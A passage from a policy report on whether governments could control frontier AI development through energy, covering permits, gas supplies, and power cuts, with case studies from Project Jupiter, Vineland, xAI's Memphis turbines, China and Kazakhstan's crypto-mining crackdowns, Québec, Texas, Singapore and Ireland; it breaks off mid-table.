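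Utilities have little freedom to choose their customers. State law generally requires a utility, in return for its local monopoly, to serve everyone in its area on reasonable terms and without undue discrimination. A utility can treat customers differently if they impose different costs on the grid, which is why AEP Ohio could demand 12-year payment commitments from data centers. But it can't refuse to connect a data center just because the site trains AI models. Texas passed a law in 2025 that lets the grid operator disconnect customers above 75 MW, but only when the grid is under stress. Thomas thinks the law may have encouraged more developers to generate their own power.

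A legislature could give officials the missing authority. The law would have to define the AI work it applies to, probably by computing power or by what a model can do, because a megawatt threshold would also cover ordinary cloud services. It would also have to let an agency inspect sites, give operators a way to appeal, and release utilities from their duty to serve a site that lacks the agency's approval.

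To cover off-grid sites, the law would also have to prohibit operators from running their own generators, or fuel companies from supplying them, without the same approval. A law that covered only utilities would give developers another reason to leave the grid. A moratorium bill now in Congress would avoid some of these difficulties by pausing the construction of large data centers regardless of what they are used for.

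A state that acted alone might conflict with federal law. Only the federal government may regulate radiation safety, but in 1983 the Supreme Court upheld California's ban on new nuclear plants because California's stated reason was economic. If Congress reserved AI safety to the federal government, a state could perhaps still restrict data centers to protect its land, water or electricity prices. But it would need a genuine reason of that kind and couldn't openly use the restriction to control AI.

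A more modest law could require developers to report their chips and generators when they apply for an air or siting permit. This would restore some of the information a regulator loses when a site leaves the grid. It would also be easier to pass than a ban, since developers would have less reason to oppose it.

### Project Jupiter's missing pipeline

Project Jupiter is a campus for Oracle and OpenAI at Santa Teresa, in southern New Mexico. Local and state governments both supported the project at first. Doña Ana County approved $165 billion in industrial revenue bonds and a 30-year property tax break, according to Thomas. A 2025 state law exempted microgrids (small private power networks) from New Mexico's renewable energy requirements. In *How a law to allow microgrids made way*, Guzmán (2026) reports that critics said a last-minute amendment to the law amounted to an "end run around public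 regulation" for the project.

Opposition to the planned gas turbines and diesel generators was more effective. In April 2026 the developers replaced them with up to 2.45 GW of fuel cells, which emit far less nitrogen oxide. The amount of computing stayed about the same, because the developers could address the objection to pollution without giving up any chips.

The fuel cells still need gas. Energy Transfer, a Texas pipeline company, applied to FERC early in 2026 for permission to build a line to the site. Part of the route crosses state trust land, which New Mexico's elected land commissioner manages to raise money for schools and other public institutions. The commissioner, Stephanie Garcia Richard, refused the crossing in March. In July she turned down a request to reconsider (Schulz, 2026, *New Mexico land commissioner again rejects pipeline request for Project Jupiter*).

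The commissioner objected to the small revenue the pipeline would bring and its environmental effects on trust land, according to D'Ammassa's *NM land commissioner blocks Project Jupiter pipeline again* (2026). She also argued that it would benefit the project's investors but not state lands, according to KSFR's *New Mexico land commissioner blocks Project Jupiter-related pipeline* (2026). Her reasons had nothing to do with AI. A commissioner who manages land for income can reasonably refuse a bad deal, but a better offer or a different route would answer most of these objections.

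The dispute was still going on in October. New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, called FERC's review of the pipeline "inadequate" (Bowling, 2026, *New Mexico AG challenges federal commission’s review*). Campaigners were also fighting the project's state air permit. *Project Jupiter in New Mexico* (Ceballos, 2026) describes an August protest outside the environment department in Santa Fe.

Oracle was considering trucking in gas, according to *Oracle to consider delivering natural gas by truck to Project Jupiter* (Gentin, 2026). A tanker truck holds about 18 tonnes of liquefied natural gas, enough for a fuel cell to generate roughly 125 megawatt-hours. Running all 2.45 GW for a day would take about 470 truckloads, or one every three minutes. The first 100 MW would need about 19 a day. Trucks could therefore supply the first 100 MW but probably not the whole campus.

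So far the refusal has delayed the project but not stopped it. Thomas doubts that the campus will meet its 2027 target and expects the full project to extend into 2028. The pipeline is only part of the reason, since no buildings had started going up by April 2026.

The commissioner's refusal may not last either. In PennEast Pipeline Co. v. New Jersey (2021), the Supreme Court ruled that a pipeline company with a FERC certificate can take state-owned land along its route if it pays for it. Energy Transfer could probably do the same in New Mexico if FERC approves its line. Term limits also require Garcia Richard to leave office on 31 December 2026, and her successor could reverse the decision. Even if the refusal stands, OpenAI has other sites, including the off-grid campus in Shackelford County, Texas.

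### Vineland's unpermitted generators

In Vineland, New Jersey, a developer called DataOne is building the data center for Nebius's $17.4 billion computing contract with Microsoft. Nebius promised to deliver the computing in nine stages, seven of which depend on a 400 MW on-site gas plant. The plant was due to start in 2026, but in the middle of that year those seven stages were held up because Nebius was still struggling to get an air permit for it.

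In August 2026 a journalist flew a thermal camera over the site and found that the data center was running at least 45 of its 62 gas generators without permits (Simon 2026, *One of East Coast’s largest data centers accused of ‘violating federal law’*). Each generator is about as big as a truck trailer. Off-grid generators may be easy to see from the air, but only if someone looks for them. Public records later showed that the site had been emitting large amounts of pollution for nearly a year before state regulators stepped in (Simon 2026, *REVEALED*).

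In September, New Jersey fined DataOne $1.07 million over 62 gas generators at its Vineland data center. The state called the fine by far its largest enforcement action against a data center. The generators had a combined capacity of about 123 MW, according to Marcellus Drilling News' *NJ Hits Vineland Data Center with $1.07M Fine Over 62 Gas Generators* (2026). At the rate Microsoft pays Nebius, 90 MW of computing, roughly what 45 of the generators could supply, would earn $1.07 million in about nine hours. DataOne receives only part of that money, but a fine of this size is unlikely to deter a developer whose customer is waiting.

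WHYY's *Vineland data center fined $1M for operating natural gas generators without permit* (2026) reports that residents have continued to object to noise and air pollution. Nebius may now switch to cleaner equipment, as Oracle did in New Mexico. In May, Nebius signed an agreement for 328 MW of fuel cells at an undisclosed American site, which Thomas thinks is probably Vineland. If he is right, the permit dispute will have delayed several stages of the contract and changed how the site makes its electricity. It would have stopped the project only if Microsoft had cancelled because of the delays.

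### xAI's turbines in Memphis and Southaven

xAI, now part of SpaceX, has gone furthest in running first and getting permits later. The county health department issued a permit for 15 turbines at its Colossus data center in Memphis only in July 2025, about a year after the first ones arrived. Lawyers for local groups say that at least 35 turbines had operated there without one.

xAI then built a second power plant across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi, to supply Colossus 2. In July 2025 Mississippi's environmental agency told xAI that turbines on trailers didn't need air permits if each stayed less than a year. The agency treated them as mobile sources and called them "temporary-mobile", according to Mississippi Free Press' *Mississippi Permit Board Grants xAI’s Request for 41 Southaven Gas Turbines*. xAI had 27 turbines running by the end of 2025.

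In March 2026 the state's permit board unanimously approved 41 permanent turbines (Stribling, 2026, *Mississippi regulators approve permit for xAI gas turbines in Southaven*). The review took about seven months, but Colossus 2 didn't have to wait because the trailers were already supplying it with power. The NAACP and two other groups appealed, and the board upheld the permit after a hearing on 9 and 10 November (Ireland, 2026, *Mississippi Permit Board Affirms Past Ruling Allowing SpaceX’s Turbines in Southaven*).

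The number of mobile turbines kept growing. The Mississippi Commission on Environmental Quality's *Agreed Order* (2026), a settlement with xAI's subsidiary MZX Tech, lists 69 in July, with a combined capacity of almost 1.8 GW. The company agreed to bring in no more and to retire each one by a set date. In return, the state accepted that the turbines had not violated its permit rules.

Under this generous schedule, most of the turbines may stay for a full year after they arrived, and 13 may stay longer because manufacturers are late delivering the permanent ones. If xAI follows the schedule, it will still have 42 mobile turbines with a capacity of 1.2 GW on site at the start of 2027, and it will retire the last of them that July. Suppliers have therefore delayed the permanent plant more than regulators have.

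A federal court may be less accommodating. The Clean Air Act lets citizens sue a polluter when regulators have not, and the NAACP (2026) sued xAI in April. The Justice Department tried to end the case, citing national security and the military's use of xAI's model, Grok, according to Bot Mutiny's *xAI Loses Bid to Dismiss NAACP Turbine Lawsuit* (2026). Judge Debra Brown refused on 19 October. She found that the Act gives the government no right to dismiss a citizen's suit on its own, according to *Judge throws out U.S. DOJ attempt to deny communities' day in court* (2026), a statement by Earthjustice, which represents the NAACP.

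On 30 October Brown also rejected xAI's own request to dismiss the case. She ruled that the Southaven turbines are not mobile sources under the federally approved rules, regardless of what the state had told the company. She has not yet decided whether xAI broke the law or, if so, what it would have to do.

The NAACP is asking for pollution controls and penalties of up to $124,426 a day for each violation. If the court counted each of the original 27 turbines as a separate violation, the maximum would be about $3.4 million a day. At $11 million per megawatt per year, 495 MW of computing brings in almost $15 million a day. xAI could pay the maximum penalty and keep more than three-quarters of its revenue, before other costs, so an order to shut down the turbines would affect it much more than the fines.

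Water rules have had even less effect. State inspectors confirmed in July that xAI had started building on about 30 acres in Southaven without the permits that protect nearby streams. The fine is up to $25,000 a day, and xAI told investors the total might reach $6.1 million, according to Daily Press' *SpaceXAI started Southaven data center construction without water permits, Mississippi alleges* (2026). That is 0.03% of the $20 billion cost of the data center it plans there.

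Permits have not stopped or noticeably delayed xAI's computing. The Justice Department's role also suggests that environmental law may be hard to use against frontier AI. A government that depends on a company's models may defend the power plant that runs them, and it is most likely to depend on the most capable models.

### States that ask for less

Five states account for 83% of the on-site generation that American developers have announced, according to Thomas. Most of them have plenty of gas and rules that favour fast construction.

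A 2025 Ohio law created a 45-day approval process for power plants that serve a single site. The state doesn't have to notify the public, hold a hearing or consult local officials. Residents may therefore learn of a plant only after the state has approved it, when it is much harder to stop. Plants still need a federal air permit, so full approval can take longer than 45 days. The state can also delay a project, as with Vantage, a data center company that has to refile its application for a 1.3 GW plant.

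Wyoming's Industrial Siting Act requires large projects to undergo a review that takes about 18 months. Some developers avoid it by building in existing industrial parks. Project Jade, the developer Crusoe's planned project in Wyoming, recently won approval for up to 10 GW. That is about a third of the power that Epoch AI estimated all the world's AI chips would need at the end of 2025.

Since so much of the planned capacity is in five states, their governments could in principle restrict most of it. They are unlikely to, because developers chose these states for their light regulation and the states compete for the investment. If one state tightened its rules, a developer that had not yet started building could move to another.

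A state has more power over a running site than over a planned one, because the owner can't easily move the buildings, pipeline and power plant. But an operator with valid permits has strong legal protection against new rules, and courts may require the state to pay compensation if it closes the site. The state can refuse permits most easily before construction, when the developer can also most easily go elsewhere.

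### Local votes and state moratoria

Local opposition to data centers has become a serious political force. On 3 November 2026, American voters sided against data centers in nearly every local ballot measure about them. CNBC counted 41 such measures in 10 states. The news outlet Capital B reported that the industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota.

State legislators have proposed broader bans. A New York bill introduced in February 2026 would stop new permits for large data centers for at least three years. In April, Maine's legislature passed a temporary ban on data centers above 20 MW, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it because it made no exception for a project at a former paper mill.

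Land-use bans have an advantage over controls on electricity because they apply whether or not a site uses the grid. If enough counties adopted them, developers would have to compete for the remaining sites, and some would build later than they planned. That delay may be useful to someone who wants to slow AI as a whole.

These measures would be hard to use deliberately, though. Voters mostly object to higher electricity bills, water use and pollution. *The data center backlash comes for SpaceXAI's Colossus* (Gaffney, 2026) describes disputes that are also about permits and pollution. A developer can often meet such objections by paying for its own power, recycling its water or buying cleaner generators, and the AI work continues as before. AI safety campaigners who join a local coalition may see their allies settle for terms that do nothing about AI.

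A local ban also stops a data center for hospital records as readily as one for frontier training. It leaves existing sites alone, so a developer could fit a 16 MW cluster into an existing data center without any new local approval. The national effect is uncertain because a project rejected in one county may move to another. Local votes can probably make AI data centers slower and more expensive to build, but they can't target a particular developer or kind of model.

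### Gas pipelines

A gas plant needs fuel every hour it runs, so fuel could in principle control a site long after its permits are in place.

Gas is bulky and hard to store at a data center, so a large gas plant there usually depends on a branch line from a main pipeline. If the pipeline company closed the valve on that line, the plant would stop within hours, and no other customer would lose gas. Cutting off gas can therefore be more precise than cutting off electricity, since a power line to a data center may also serve its neighbours.

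The difficulty is again legal authority. Federal law prohibits interstate pipeline companies from unduly discriminating between customers, much as state law does for electric utilities. A government that wanted to cut off a site's gas because of its AI work would need a new law, and would have to apply it to a company that had probably invested billions of dollars relying on the old one.

Operators can also prepare for a cutoff by connecting a site to two pipelines, keeping diesel generators or staying connected to the grid as a backup. Some plants will sit close to gas fields. In Pennsylvania, for example, producers are starting to sell directly to data centers in the same basin, so the gas may travel only a short distance. A pipeline that stays within Texas generally needs no approval from FERC, and the state has good reason to welcome it.

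A 1 GW plant can't run for long without a pipeline, but a 16 MW plant would need only about three truckloads of liquefied gas a day. To stop a site that small, a government would have to track fuel deliveries, and many factories and remote mines receive similar deliveries.

### Gas by sea and nuclear fuel

Countries that import gas by ship are more exposed to supply disruptions. About a fifth of the world's liquefied natural gas normally passes through the Strait of Hormuz, most of it from Qatar, so the 2026 crisis there made imported gas a riskier way to power new data centers in places such as Japan, Taiwan and Singapore. In Taiwan, chip production also depends on gas, which generates a large share of the electricity that TSMC uses to make AI chips.

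Such a crisis would affect American on-site plants much less. They burn domestic gas, and exporters can't ship much more of it abroad when foreign prices rise because their terminals already run close to capacity. The Gulf states have their own gas too, but the turbines and transformers for a campus in Abu Dhabi normally arrive by sea. If ships can't pass through the strait, the developer has to unload the equipment elsewhere and bring it overland, or wait.

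A blockade is far too blunt to serve as an AI control because it cuts off homes and hospitals along with data centers. But the crisis gave developers a reason to prefer countries with their own fuel, and a government that controls its own fuel is harder for others to pressure.

Nuclear fuel has fewer suppliers. Russia's Rosatom, China's CNNC, France's Orano and the European company Urenco enrich nearly all the world's uranium. But a conventional reactor refuels only every 18 to 24 months, so cutting off its fuel supply would take a long time to stop a data center.

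## What happened when governments cut or rationed power to computing

No government is known to have cut off an AI data center's electricity because of the models running there. The closest precedents are cryptocurrency miners, whom authorities in China and Kazakhstan disconnected, and ordinary data centers, which several governments have made wait for power or accept interruptions. Within days or weeks, the authorities usually stopped the computing they knew about, but much of it then moved abroad or continued in secret.

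### China's ban on Bitcoin mining

Bitcoin miners run specialised computers that guess numbers, and the first miner to find one that meets a target earns new bitcoins. The hash rate is the number of guesses all miners make each second, so a country's share of it is roughly its share of the computing power used for mining. Most miners join pools, which combine their members' guesses and divide the rewards.

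The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance (CCAF), a research group at the University of Cambridge, mapped Bitcoin mining using data from several mining pools, which estimated how much of their hash rate came from each country from their members' internet addresses. According to the CCAF's *Methodology*, this sample covered 32% to 38% of the network. Rauchs (2021) found in *New data reveals timeline of China’s bitcoin mining exodus* that China's share of mining had already fallen from 75.5% in September 2019 to 46% in April 2021, before the ban.

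In May 2021 a committee of China's cabinet called for a crackdown on cryptocurrency mining, and the provinces carried it out. On 18 June, Sichuan ordered power companies to stop supplying 26 mines within two days. Rauchs's *Geographic shift* (2021) reports that the global hash rate fell 38% that month and that mining pools recorded no mining in mainland China in July and August. A national notice in September prohibited new mines and barred power companies from supplying existing ones, according to Xinhua's *China to tighten clampdown on virtual currency mining* (2021).

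Under the ban, the government cut the power and also told banks to call in loans, and courts began to treat mining contracts as void. The machines stopped so quickly because they lost power.

Mining recovered elsewhere in less than six months. The global hash rate reached its lowest point on 27 June and was almost back to its earlier level by 21 December, according to the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Bitcoin mining* (2022). The American share rose from 16.8% in April to 35.4% in August, and Kazakhstan's from 8.2% to 18.1%. These shares overstate the migration, because a fall in China's mining raises every other country's share even if mining there hasn't grown. But American mining also grew in absolute terms, from 26 exahashes (a billion billion guesses each) per second in June to 71 the following January. Some of that growth came from new machines and some from machines moved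 from China.

Before the ban, many Chinese miners already trucked their machines from Xinjiang to Sichuan each year for the cheap hydropower of the rainy season. In 2020 this raised Sichuan's share of the country's mining from 14.9% to 61.1%.

Other miners stayed in China and hid their location. China's recorded share of Bitcoin mining jumped from zero in August 2021 to 22.3% in September. Nobody could have built that many secret mines in a month, so the CCAF thinks many miners had never stopped and had routed their traffic through foreign servers. This also explains the implausibly high shares recorded for Germany and Ireland. As the miners grew more confident, they switched to Chinese servers and reappeared in the data. The recorded fall to zero therefore overstated the true drop, the size of which is unknown.

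Officials could look for banned miners through their internet traffic or their electricity use. A mining machine has to contact its pool, so investigators could trace its internet address and then the electricity account at that location. In Jiangsu province they found about 4,500 addresses, a fifth of which belonged to public institutions, according to Fortune's *Hundreds of banned crypto miners were using electricity at China’s state firms* (2021). The mining there used 260,000 kilowatt-hours a day, an average of 11 MW and about 0.01% of the province's demand. The central government also told local officials to look for abnormal electricity use, but this would hardly have revealed such small loads inside a university or a state company.

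Some crypto miners posed as data researchers or storage facilities, according to BNN Bloomberg's *China warns state firms on crypto mining, mulls punitive steps*. In 2022 Shanghai responded by telling every data center operator to inspect its own sites and sign a pledge not to mine. The Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization's *关于签署不参与虚拟货币“挖矿”行为信用承诺书的通知* (2022) threatened anyone who broke it with higher electricity prices and a mark on their credit record.

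Mining continues in China despite the ban. *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update* (Philpot, 2026) puts China's share of the network at 12.2% in mid-2026, or 115 EH/s. That is probably more computing than before the ban, when China had 46% of roughly 150 EH/s, or about 69 EH/s. Recent machines use about 20 joules per trillion guesses, so running 115 EH/s on them would take about 2.3 GW, more than OpenAI's entire capacity at the end of 2025. Older machines would need more.

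Philpot works for Luxor, a company that sells services to miners, and his estimate isn't directly comparable with the CCAF's. But equipment sales also suggest that mining in China recovered. The Chinese share of revenue at Canaan, which makes mining machines, rose from 2.8% in 2022 to 30.3% in 2024, according to Blockhead's *China reclaims position as major bitcoin mining hub despite 2021 ban* (2025). Some local governments probably tolerate mines that buy surplus power, so the recovery may be due as much to officials' unwillingness to enforce the ban as to miners' success in hiding. Recent enforcement in Xinjiang has reduced China's mining again.

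### Kazakhstan's power cuts

Kazakhstan received many of the cryptocurrency mining machines that left China, and its grid couldn't meet the demand. Electricity consumption grew 8% in 2021, compared with 1% to 2% in a normal year, according to *The Geopolitics behind the Cryptocurrency Mining in Kazakhstan*. KEGOC, the national grid operator, first imposed a 380 MW limit on miners. On 21 January 2022 it sent a memo cancelling all planned supply to them from 24 January to the end of the month, according to CoinDesk's *Kazakh Crypto Miners Cut Off From Electricity Supply Until End of January* (2022).

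The miners' trade association said the cuts had actually begun on 17 January and were costing its members about $1 million a day, according to Neftegaz.RU's *Kazakhstan power operator cuts crypto miners off the grid*. Whichever start date is right, KEGOC needed only a few days to stop the miners it knew about. The cuts didn't prevent a blackout on 25 January, when a major power line failed and much of Kazakhstan, Uzbekistan and Kyrgyzstan lost power. Miners were already offline by then, according to Bloomberg's *Kazakhstan Unplugged Bitcoin Miners Before Blackout Hit Region* (2022).

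Unregistered miners took longer to find. The energy ministry and the police formed mobile inspection groups, which shut down 34 illegal sites with a combined 202 MW between 18 and 20 February, according to the Prime Minister of Kazakhstan's *Prime Minister Alikhan Smailov instructs to take decisive action against grey mining*. The average site drew about 6 MW, enough to stand out on a local network, but these mines had kept running until inspectors searched for them.

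By mid-March, 106 crypto mines in Kazakhstan had closed. Owners shut 55 voluntarily and the authorities forced the other 51 to close, according to The Block's *Kazakhstan has confiscated nearly $200 million in mining equipment from unregistered miners*. Investigators seized 67,000 machines, which would draw about 200 MW at roughly 3 kilowatts each. CoinDesk's *Kazakhstan Crackdown Forces 106 More Crypto Mines to Close* (2022) lists several prominent people involved in mining, including the former president's brother and the chairman of a power company with more than two million customers. Utilities whose executives have an interest in mining can hardly be relied on to report suspicious loads.

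Legal miners suffered too. Nearly a third of the registered mines had reportedly left the country by March (Sharma, 2022, *Kazakhstan clamps down crypto mining operations*), though the evidence for that figure is weak. Registered mines are the first to lose power in a shortage because the grid operator has their addresses. Repeated cuts therefore encourage miners to leave or stay unregistered.

It is hard to say how much computing the January cut stopped, because the CCAF's published figures end that month. Kazakhstan still had 24.8 EH/s then, down from a peak of 27.3 in October. Philpot puts the country at about 15 EH/s in mid-2026, or 1.6% of a network that had grown fivefold. He attributes the decline to years of electricity rationing, rules that force miners to sell their coins through a local exchange, and action against illegal mines. Kazakhstan's share has fallen further than China's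 since early 2022, even though Kazakhstan never banned mining outright.

Iran's hash rate fell from about 9 EH/s to 2 after American and Israeli strikes damaged its energy infrastructure in February 2026, and it has stayed there. A government that restricts private computing may also exempt its own. Venezuela reaffirmed a complete ban on mining in May, but its hash rate rose by about a fifth, probably because the state mines with power that the grid can't use.

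### Québec's separate rate for blockchain computing

Hydro-Québec, the public utility in the Canadian province of Québec, charges customers according to what their computers do. Its Rate CB applies to anyone with at least 50 kilowatts of equipment for cryptocurrency mining or similar work. In return for a supply, these customers have to accept interruptions. The terms appear in Hydro-Québec's *Modifications proposées au tarif pour usage cryptographique appliqué aux chaînes de blocs* (2026), which sets out the current rate beside the one the utility wants. (Prices in this part are in Canadian dollars unless stated otherwise.)

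When the grid is short of power, Hydro-Québec phones or emails a person the customer has named, at least two hours ahead, with the start and end times. The customer then has to cut its demand to 5% of its peak over the past 12 months. A cryptocurrency mine that peaked at 10 MW would have to drop to 0.5 MW. Hydro-Québec can require these cuts for up to 300 hours a year. If nobody answers, it treats the customer as having refused.

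A mine can refuse to cut back because the rate enforces its limit through price. Electricity above the 5% limit costs $1 per kilowatt-hour, so the 10 MW mine would pay $9,500 for every hour it kept running. Philpot reports that miners earn a little over US$30 a day for each thousand trillion guesses per second. With a recent machine, that comes to about 7 US cents, or 9 Canadian cents, per kilowatt-hour, so the mine would lose more than ten times what it earned.

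An AI data center could afford to refuse to cut its power use. A cloud company takes in about US$1.25, or $1.75 Canadian, for each kilowatt-hour, so it could pay the penalty and still have 75 Canadian cents left. Even if it complied, it would cut its power use for only 300 hours, or 3.4% of the year. To stop AI computing with a tariff like this, a regulator would need a much higher penalty or a breaker that the utility could open itself.

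Ordinary power prices affect the two industries just as differently. In February 2026, Hydro-Québec proposed charging blockchain computing an average of 19.5 cents per kilowatt-hour and data centers above 5 MW 13 cents, about double what large customers now pay (*A new rate for data centres and a rate adjustment for blockchains*, 2026). The blockchain rate is twice what a typical miner earns per kilowatt-hour at today's bitcoin price, so it could close many of the mines, which draw about 115 MW in total. The data center rate would be about 7% of an AI cloud company's revenue, and the increase will probably not deter data centers, according to Noovo Info's *La hausse des tarifs d'électricité ne devrait pas dissuader les centres de données* (2026).

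Québec's experience is more encouraging about legal authority. American utilities generally can't refuse a customer because of what its computers do, but Québec's energy regulator has approved a separate customer category for blockchain computing. Since February 2023, new projects of 5 MW or more have also needed a minister's permission to connect, according to Hydro-Québec's *Québec's blockchain industry*. A minister could in principle use that power to favour some AI projects over others. If Hydro-Québec discovers within five years that a customer who declared another purpose when asking to connect is mining cryptocurrency, it can charge the customer for connection work that other users get free.

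Courts can overturn such rules. In October 2026 a judge struck down the government decrees behind Hydro-Québec's new rates for data centres, but the utility is still seeking the increases, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Hydro-Québec to boost rates for data centres despite court ruling* (2026). The regulator, the Régie de l’énergie, was still asking for evidence on 24 November, according to its *Liste des pièces du projet R-4333-2026* (2026).

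### Emergency disconnection in Texas

Unlike Québec's tariff, Texas's Senate Bill 6 (SB6) lets the grid operator, ERCOT, disconnect customers of 75 MW or more before it blacks out homes. The governor signed the bill in June 2025, and the compulsory cuts apply to sites that connect after the end of that year. In an emergency, the process would run roughly as follows.

1. ERCOT sees that supply may fall short. It calls on its reserve power plants and on customers it pays to reduce demand.
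2. If it still expects to have to order blackouts, it tells the local utility that large customers must come off the grid.
3. The data center either shuts down computing or switches to its own generators. Batteries carry the load while diesel engines start, which usually takes less than a minute.
4. If the operator does neither, the utility opens the site's breakers, using equipment that has to be in place before the site connects.
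5. Once reserves recover, ERCOT lets customers return, preferably in stages, because hundreds of megawatts coming back at once could upset the grid again.

ERCOT needs large customers to stop drawing power from the grid, whether or not their chips keep running. The law encourages operators to keep them running. A new large customer must declare any backup generators that could cover at least half its demand, and ERCOT can order it to use them. Before a winter storm in January 2026, the US Energy Department similarly issued an emergency order allowing ERCOT to call on backup generators at data centers. A regulator that cut grid power to stop a dangerous AI system would fail if the data center switched to diesel generators.

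Diesel backup eventually runs out. Generating 100 MW takes about 27,000 litres of fuel an hour, so a two-day supply is 1.3 million litres. After that, the site would need nearly one tanker truck of diesel every hour. Air permits usually limit how long diesel generators may run outside an emergency, though the cases in Vineland and Memphis suggest that some operators would accept the fine. A data center with its own gas plant has no such time limit.

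Some AI sites would have to stop during an SB6 emergency, because sites built to tolerate downtime often have few or no diesel generators. But these emergencies are likely to last only hours or a few days, too short to delay a training run much.

The law would be more useful as a starting point. New sites will already have remote breakers and communication channels, so a legislature would mainly need to add a second reason for using them and extend the order to operators' own generators.

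### Singapore's pause and Johor's boom

Some governments have rationed new connections instead of interrupting existing ones. Singapore stopped approving new data centers in 2019 because it has little land and few sources of clean electricity. Data centers already used about 7% of the country's electricity. The pause lasted until early 2022, and the government then began awarding small amounts of new capacity by competition.

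In 2023 Singapore awarded about 80 MW of data center capacity to four winners: Equinix, GDS, Microsoft, and a partnership between AirTrunk and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. Applicants had to meet strict efficiency standards and show what they would contribute to the country's economy. A second competition, which opened in December 2025, offers at least 200 MW, with more for projects that bring new sources of green energy.

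Singapore's scheme is the clearest example of a government deciding which companies get power for computing. Singapore could choose among them because many companies wanted one of the few places available. It could also have asked applicants to meet AI safety conditions. Eighty megawatts is modest, but it could run about 30,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips, enough for five simultaneous training runs of 10^26 operations each.

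Meanwhile, developers turned to Johor, the Malaysian state across a narrow strait from Singapore. Land and electricity were cheaper there, and it is close enough that users in Singapore would hardly notice the delay. Johor had about 10 MW of data centers in 2021. By 2024, developers had more than 1.3 GW running, under construction or planned there, 16 times what Singapore awarded in its first competition. Much of Johor's growth came after Singapore had lifted its pause, when demand for AI computing surged, so the pause can't explain all of it.

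The move took years because developers had to build new sites, while Bitcoin miners had moved within months. It also put much of the region's new computing in Malaysia, where American officials now see a high risk that chips will be diverted to China.

Johor later became more selective as well. A state committee set up in 2024 rejected nearly 30% of applications in its first months, partly to protect water and electricity supplies. If neighbouring governments tighten their rules at about the same time, developers have fewer places to build. But nobody coordinated these decisions, and Thailand, Indonesia and others still want the investment.

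### Ireland's rules around Dublin

Ireland's experience shows that a limit on new connections works slowly. In November 2021 the energy regulator told grid companies to judge data center applications by whether the site was in a congested area, could generate its own power, and could reduce demand on request. EirGrid, which runs the national transmission network, then effectively stopped offering new connections around Dublin until 2028.

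Data centers' share of Irish electricity kept rising anyway, from 14% in 2021 to 22% in 2024. The new policy did not change existing agreements, and operators with those agreements had not yet used all the capacity the grid companies had promised them. A regulator that wanted quick results would have to reduce demand at sites already connected, which would be much harder legally and politically.

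Some developers in Ireland who couldn't get an electricity connection applied to the gas network instead, so that they could run their own power plants. In 2022 the Irish government declared that off-grid data centers running mainly on fossil fuels would not be in line with national policy. This is a rare case of a government trying to stop data centers from bypassing the grid, although it did so for climate reasons.

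In December 2025 the regulator allowed new data center connections again, with conditions. A new data center must provide generators or batteries that can match its full demand, and it must eventually cover at least 80% of its annual consumption with new Irish renewable power. The generators must take part in the electricity market so they can help the grid when supply is tight.

Ireland's requirement that every new data center have access to enough generation to replace its grid supply makes sense for a small country worried about blackouts, but it would weaken power cuts as a way to control AI. If the generators are on site, disconnecting a data center from the grid may achieve little. Texas, also for good reasons, creates a milder version of this problem by rewarding backup power.

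### How far the mining cases apply to AI

Miners and AI developers both turn electricity into computing, but they differ in ways that affect how a power cut would work.

| | Bitcoin mine | AI data center |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue per kilowatt-hour | About 7 US cents | About $1.25 for a cloud company |
| Cost of computing hardware per kilowatt | About $1,000 | About $23,000 |
| Links between machines | Hardly any needed | Very fast links for most large training runs |
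| Effect of a short power cut | Lost earnings | Training pauses, and users lose service |
| What gives it away | Contact with a mining pool, power use | Power use, cooling equipment, a large building |

(The first hardware figure comes from the value of the machines seized in Kazakhstan. The second assumes that a GB200 rack drawing 132 kilowatts costs roughly $3 million.)

Bitcoin miners can tolerate power interruptions and even profit from them. In August 2023 the American mining company Riot Platforms received $31.7 million in credits for cutting its electricity use in Texas during a heat wave, more than three times the value of the bitcoins it mined that month. Ethan Vera, Luxor's chief operating officer, told Philpot that miners can power down instantly and that the AI capacity replacing them can't yet do so. Vera has an interest in making miners look useful to the grid, and AI training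 is more flexible than he suggests, but he is probably right about AI services with customers waiting for an answer.

An AI campus is also much harder to move than a mining operation. A miner can truck air-cooled machines to any warehouse with enough power and plug them in. A GB200 rack weighs well over a tonne and needs liquid cooling, and a site for thousands of them can take years to find and build. If a government cut power to a gigawatt campus, the chips would therefore probably stay idle for longer than the Chinese mining machines did.

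A company that loses power in one country can move its work abroad faster than it can move its chips. A model with a trillion parameters stored in 8 bits each takes up about a terabyte, which a connection of 10 gigabits per second can transfer in 13 minutes. If the company has data centers abroad or can rent them, it could resume its most important work within hours, though with less computing than before because spare AI chips are scarce. A shutdown in one country would slow such a company without stopping the project the government was worried about.

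The largest AI training runs are harder to hide than mining. China's miners could scatter 2 GW among thousands of small sites because each machine guesses independently, but a frontier developer loses efficiency when it splits a training run that finely. Smaller runs are easier to hide. A run of 10^26 operations draws about as much power as three of the illegal mines that Kazakhstan's inspectors found, and it doesn't need to contact a public pool that would reveal its address. If AI developers had as strong a reason to hide as Chinese miners did, inspectors would have to rely on electricity records and tips.

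The biggest difference between cutting power to cryptocurrency miners and to AI companies may be political. Kazakhstan could disconnect its miners at three days' notice because few of its citizens depended on them, and even so, some of the owners were powerful enough to have run illegally for months. Frontier AI companies are far richer, and their customers include hospitals, banks and armed forces. A utility that cut power to a large AI campus would interrupt service to all of those customers as well as stopping the training run.

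A government could reduce that harm by requiring data center operators to say in advance which work can stop and which can't, much as grid operators already keep lists of hospitals to spare in a blackout. The data center operator could then halt training and keep essential services running. It would have to do this itself, because a breaker can only cut power to a whole building or row of racks, regardless of what computing is running there.

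## Whether energy and chip controls work better together

Chip controls work best before a chip reaches its buyer, and American rules still apply to the chip once it is abroad. Energy controls can affect chips that are already running, but mostly inside the country that adopts them. Using both could stop some evaders who would get past either one alone. The benefit would probably be modest at first, because the two American controls would rarely apply to the same developer, and the companies best able to evade one are often well placed to evade the other.

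### Who would face both controls

A chip smuggler needs front companies, false paperwork and dealers who ask few questions, while a developer avoiding an energy control needs land, generators and gas. Skill at smuggling chips is little help in avoiding energy controls, and a power plant is much harder to hide than a crate of servers. Supporters of using both controls therefore expect them to fail for different reasons.

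A second control adds protection only if an evader has to get past both. If the United States added an energy control to its current chip rules, four kinds of developer would face the following:

| Developer | American chip controls | American energy control |
|---|---|---|
| American company building at home | Don't apply, because they cover exports | Applies |
| American company building abroad | Apply, though for some countries the seller only has to report the sale | Doesn't apply |
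| Chinese company using smuggled chips in China | Apply | Doesn't apply |
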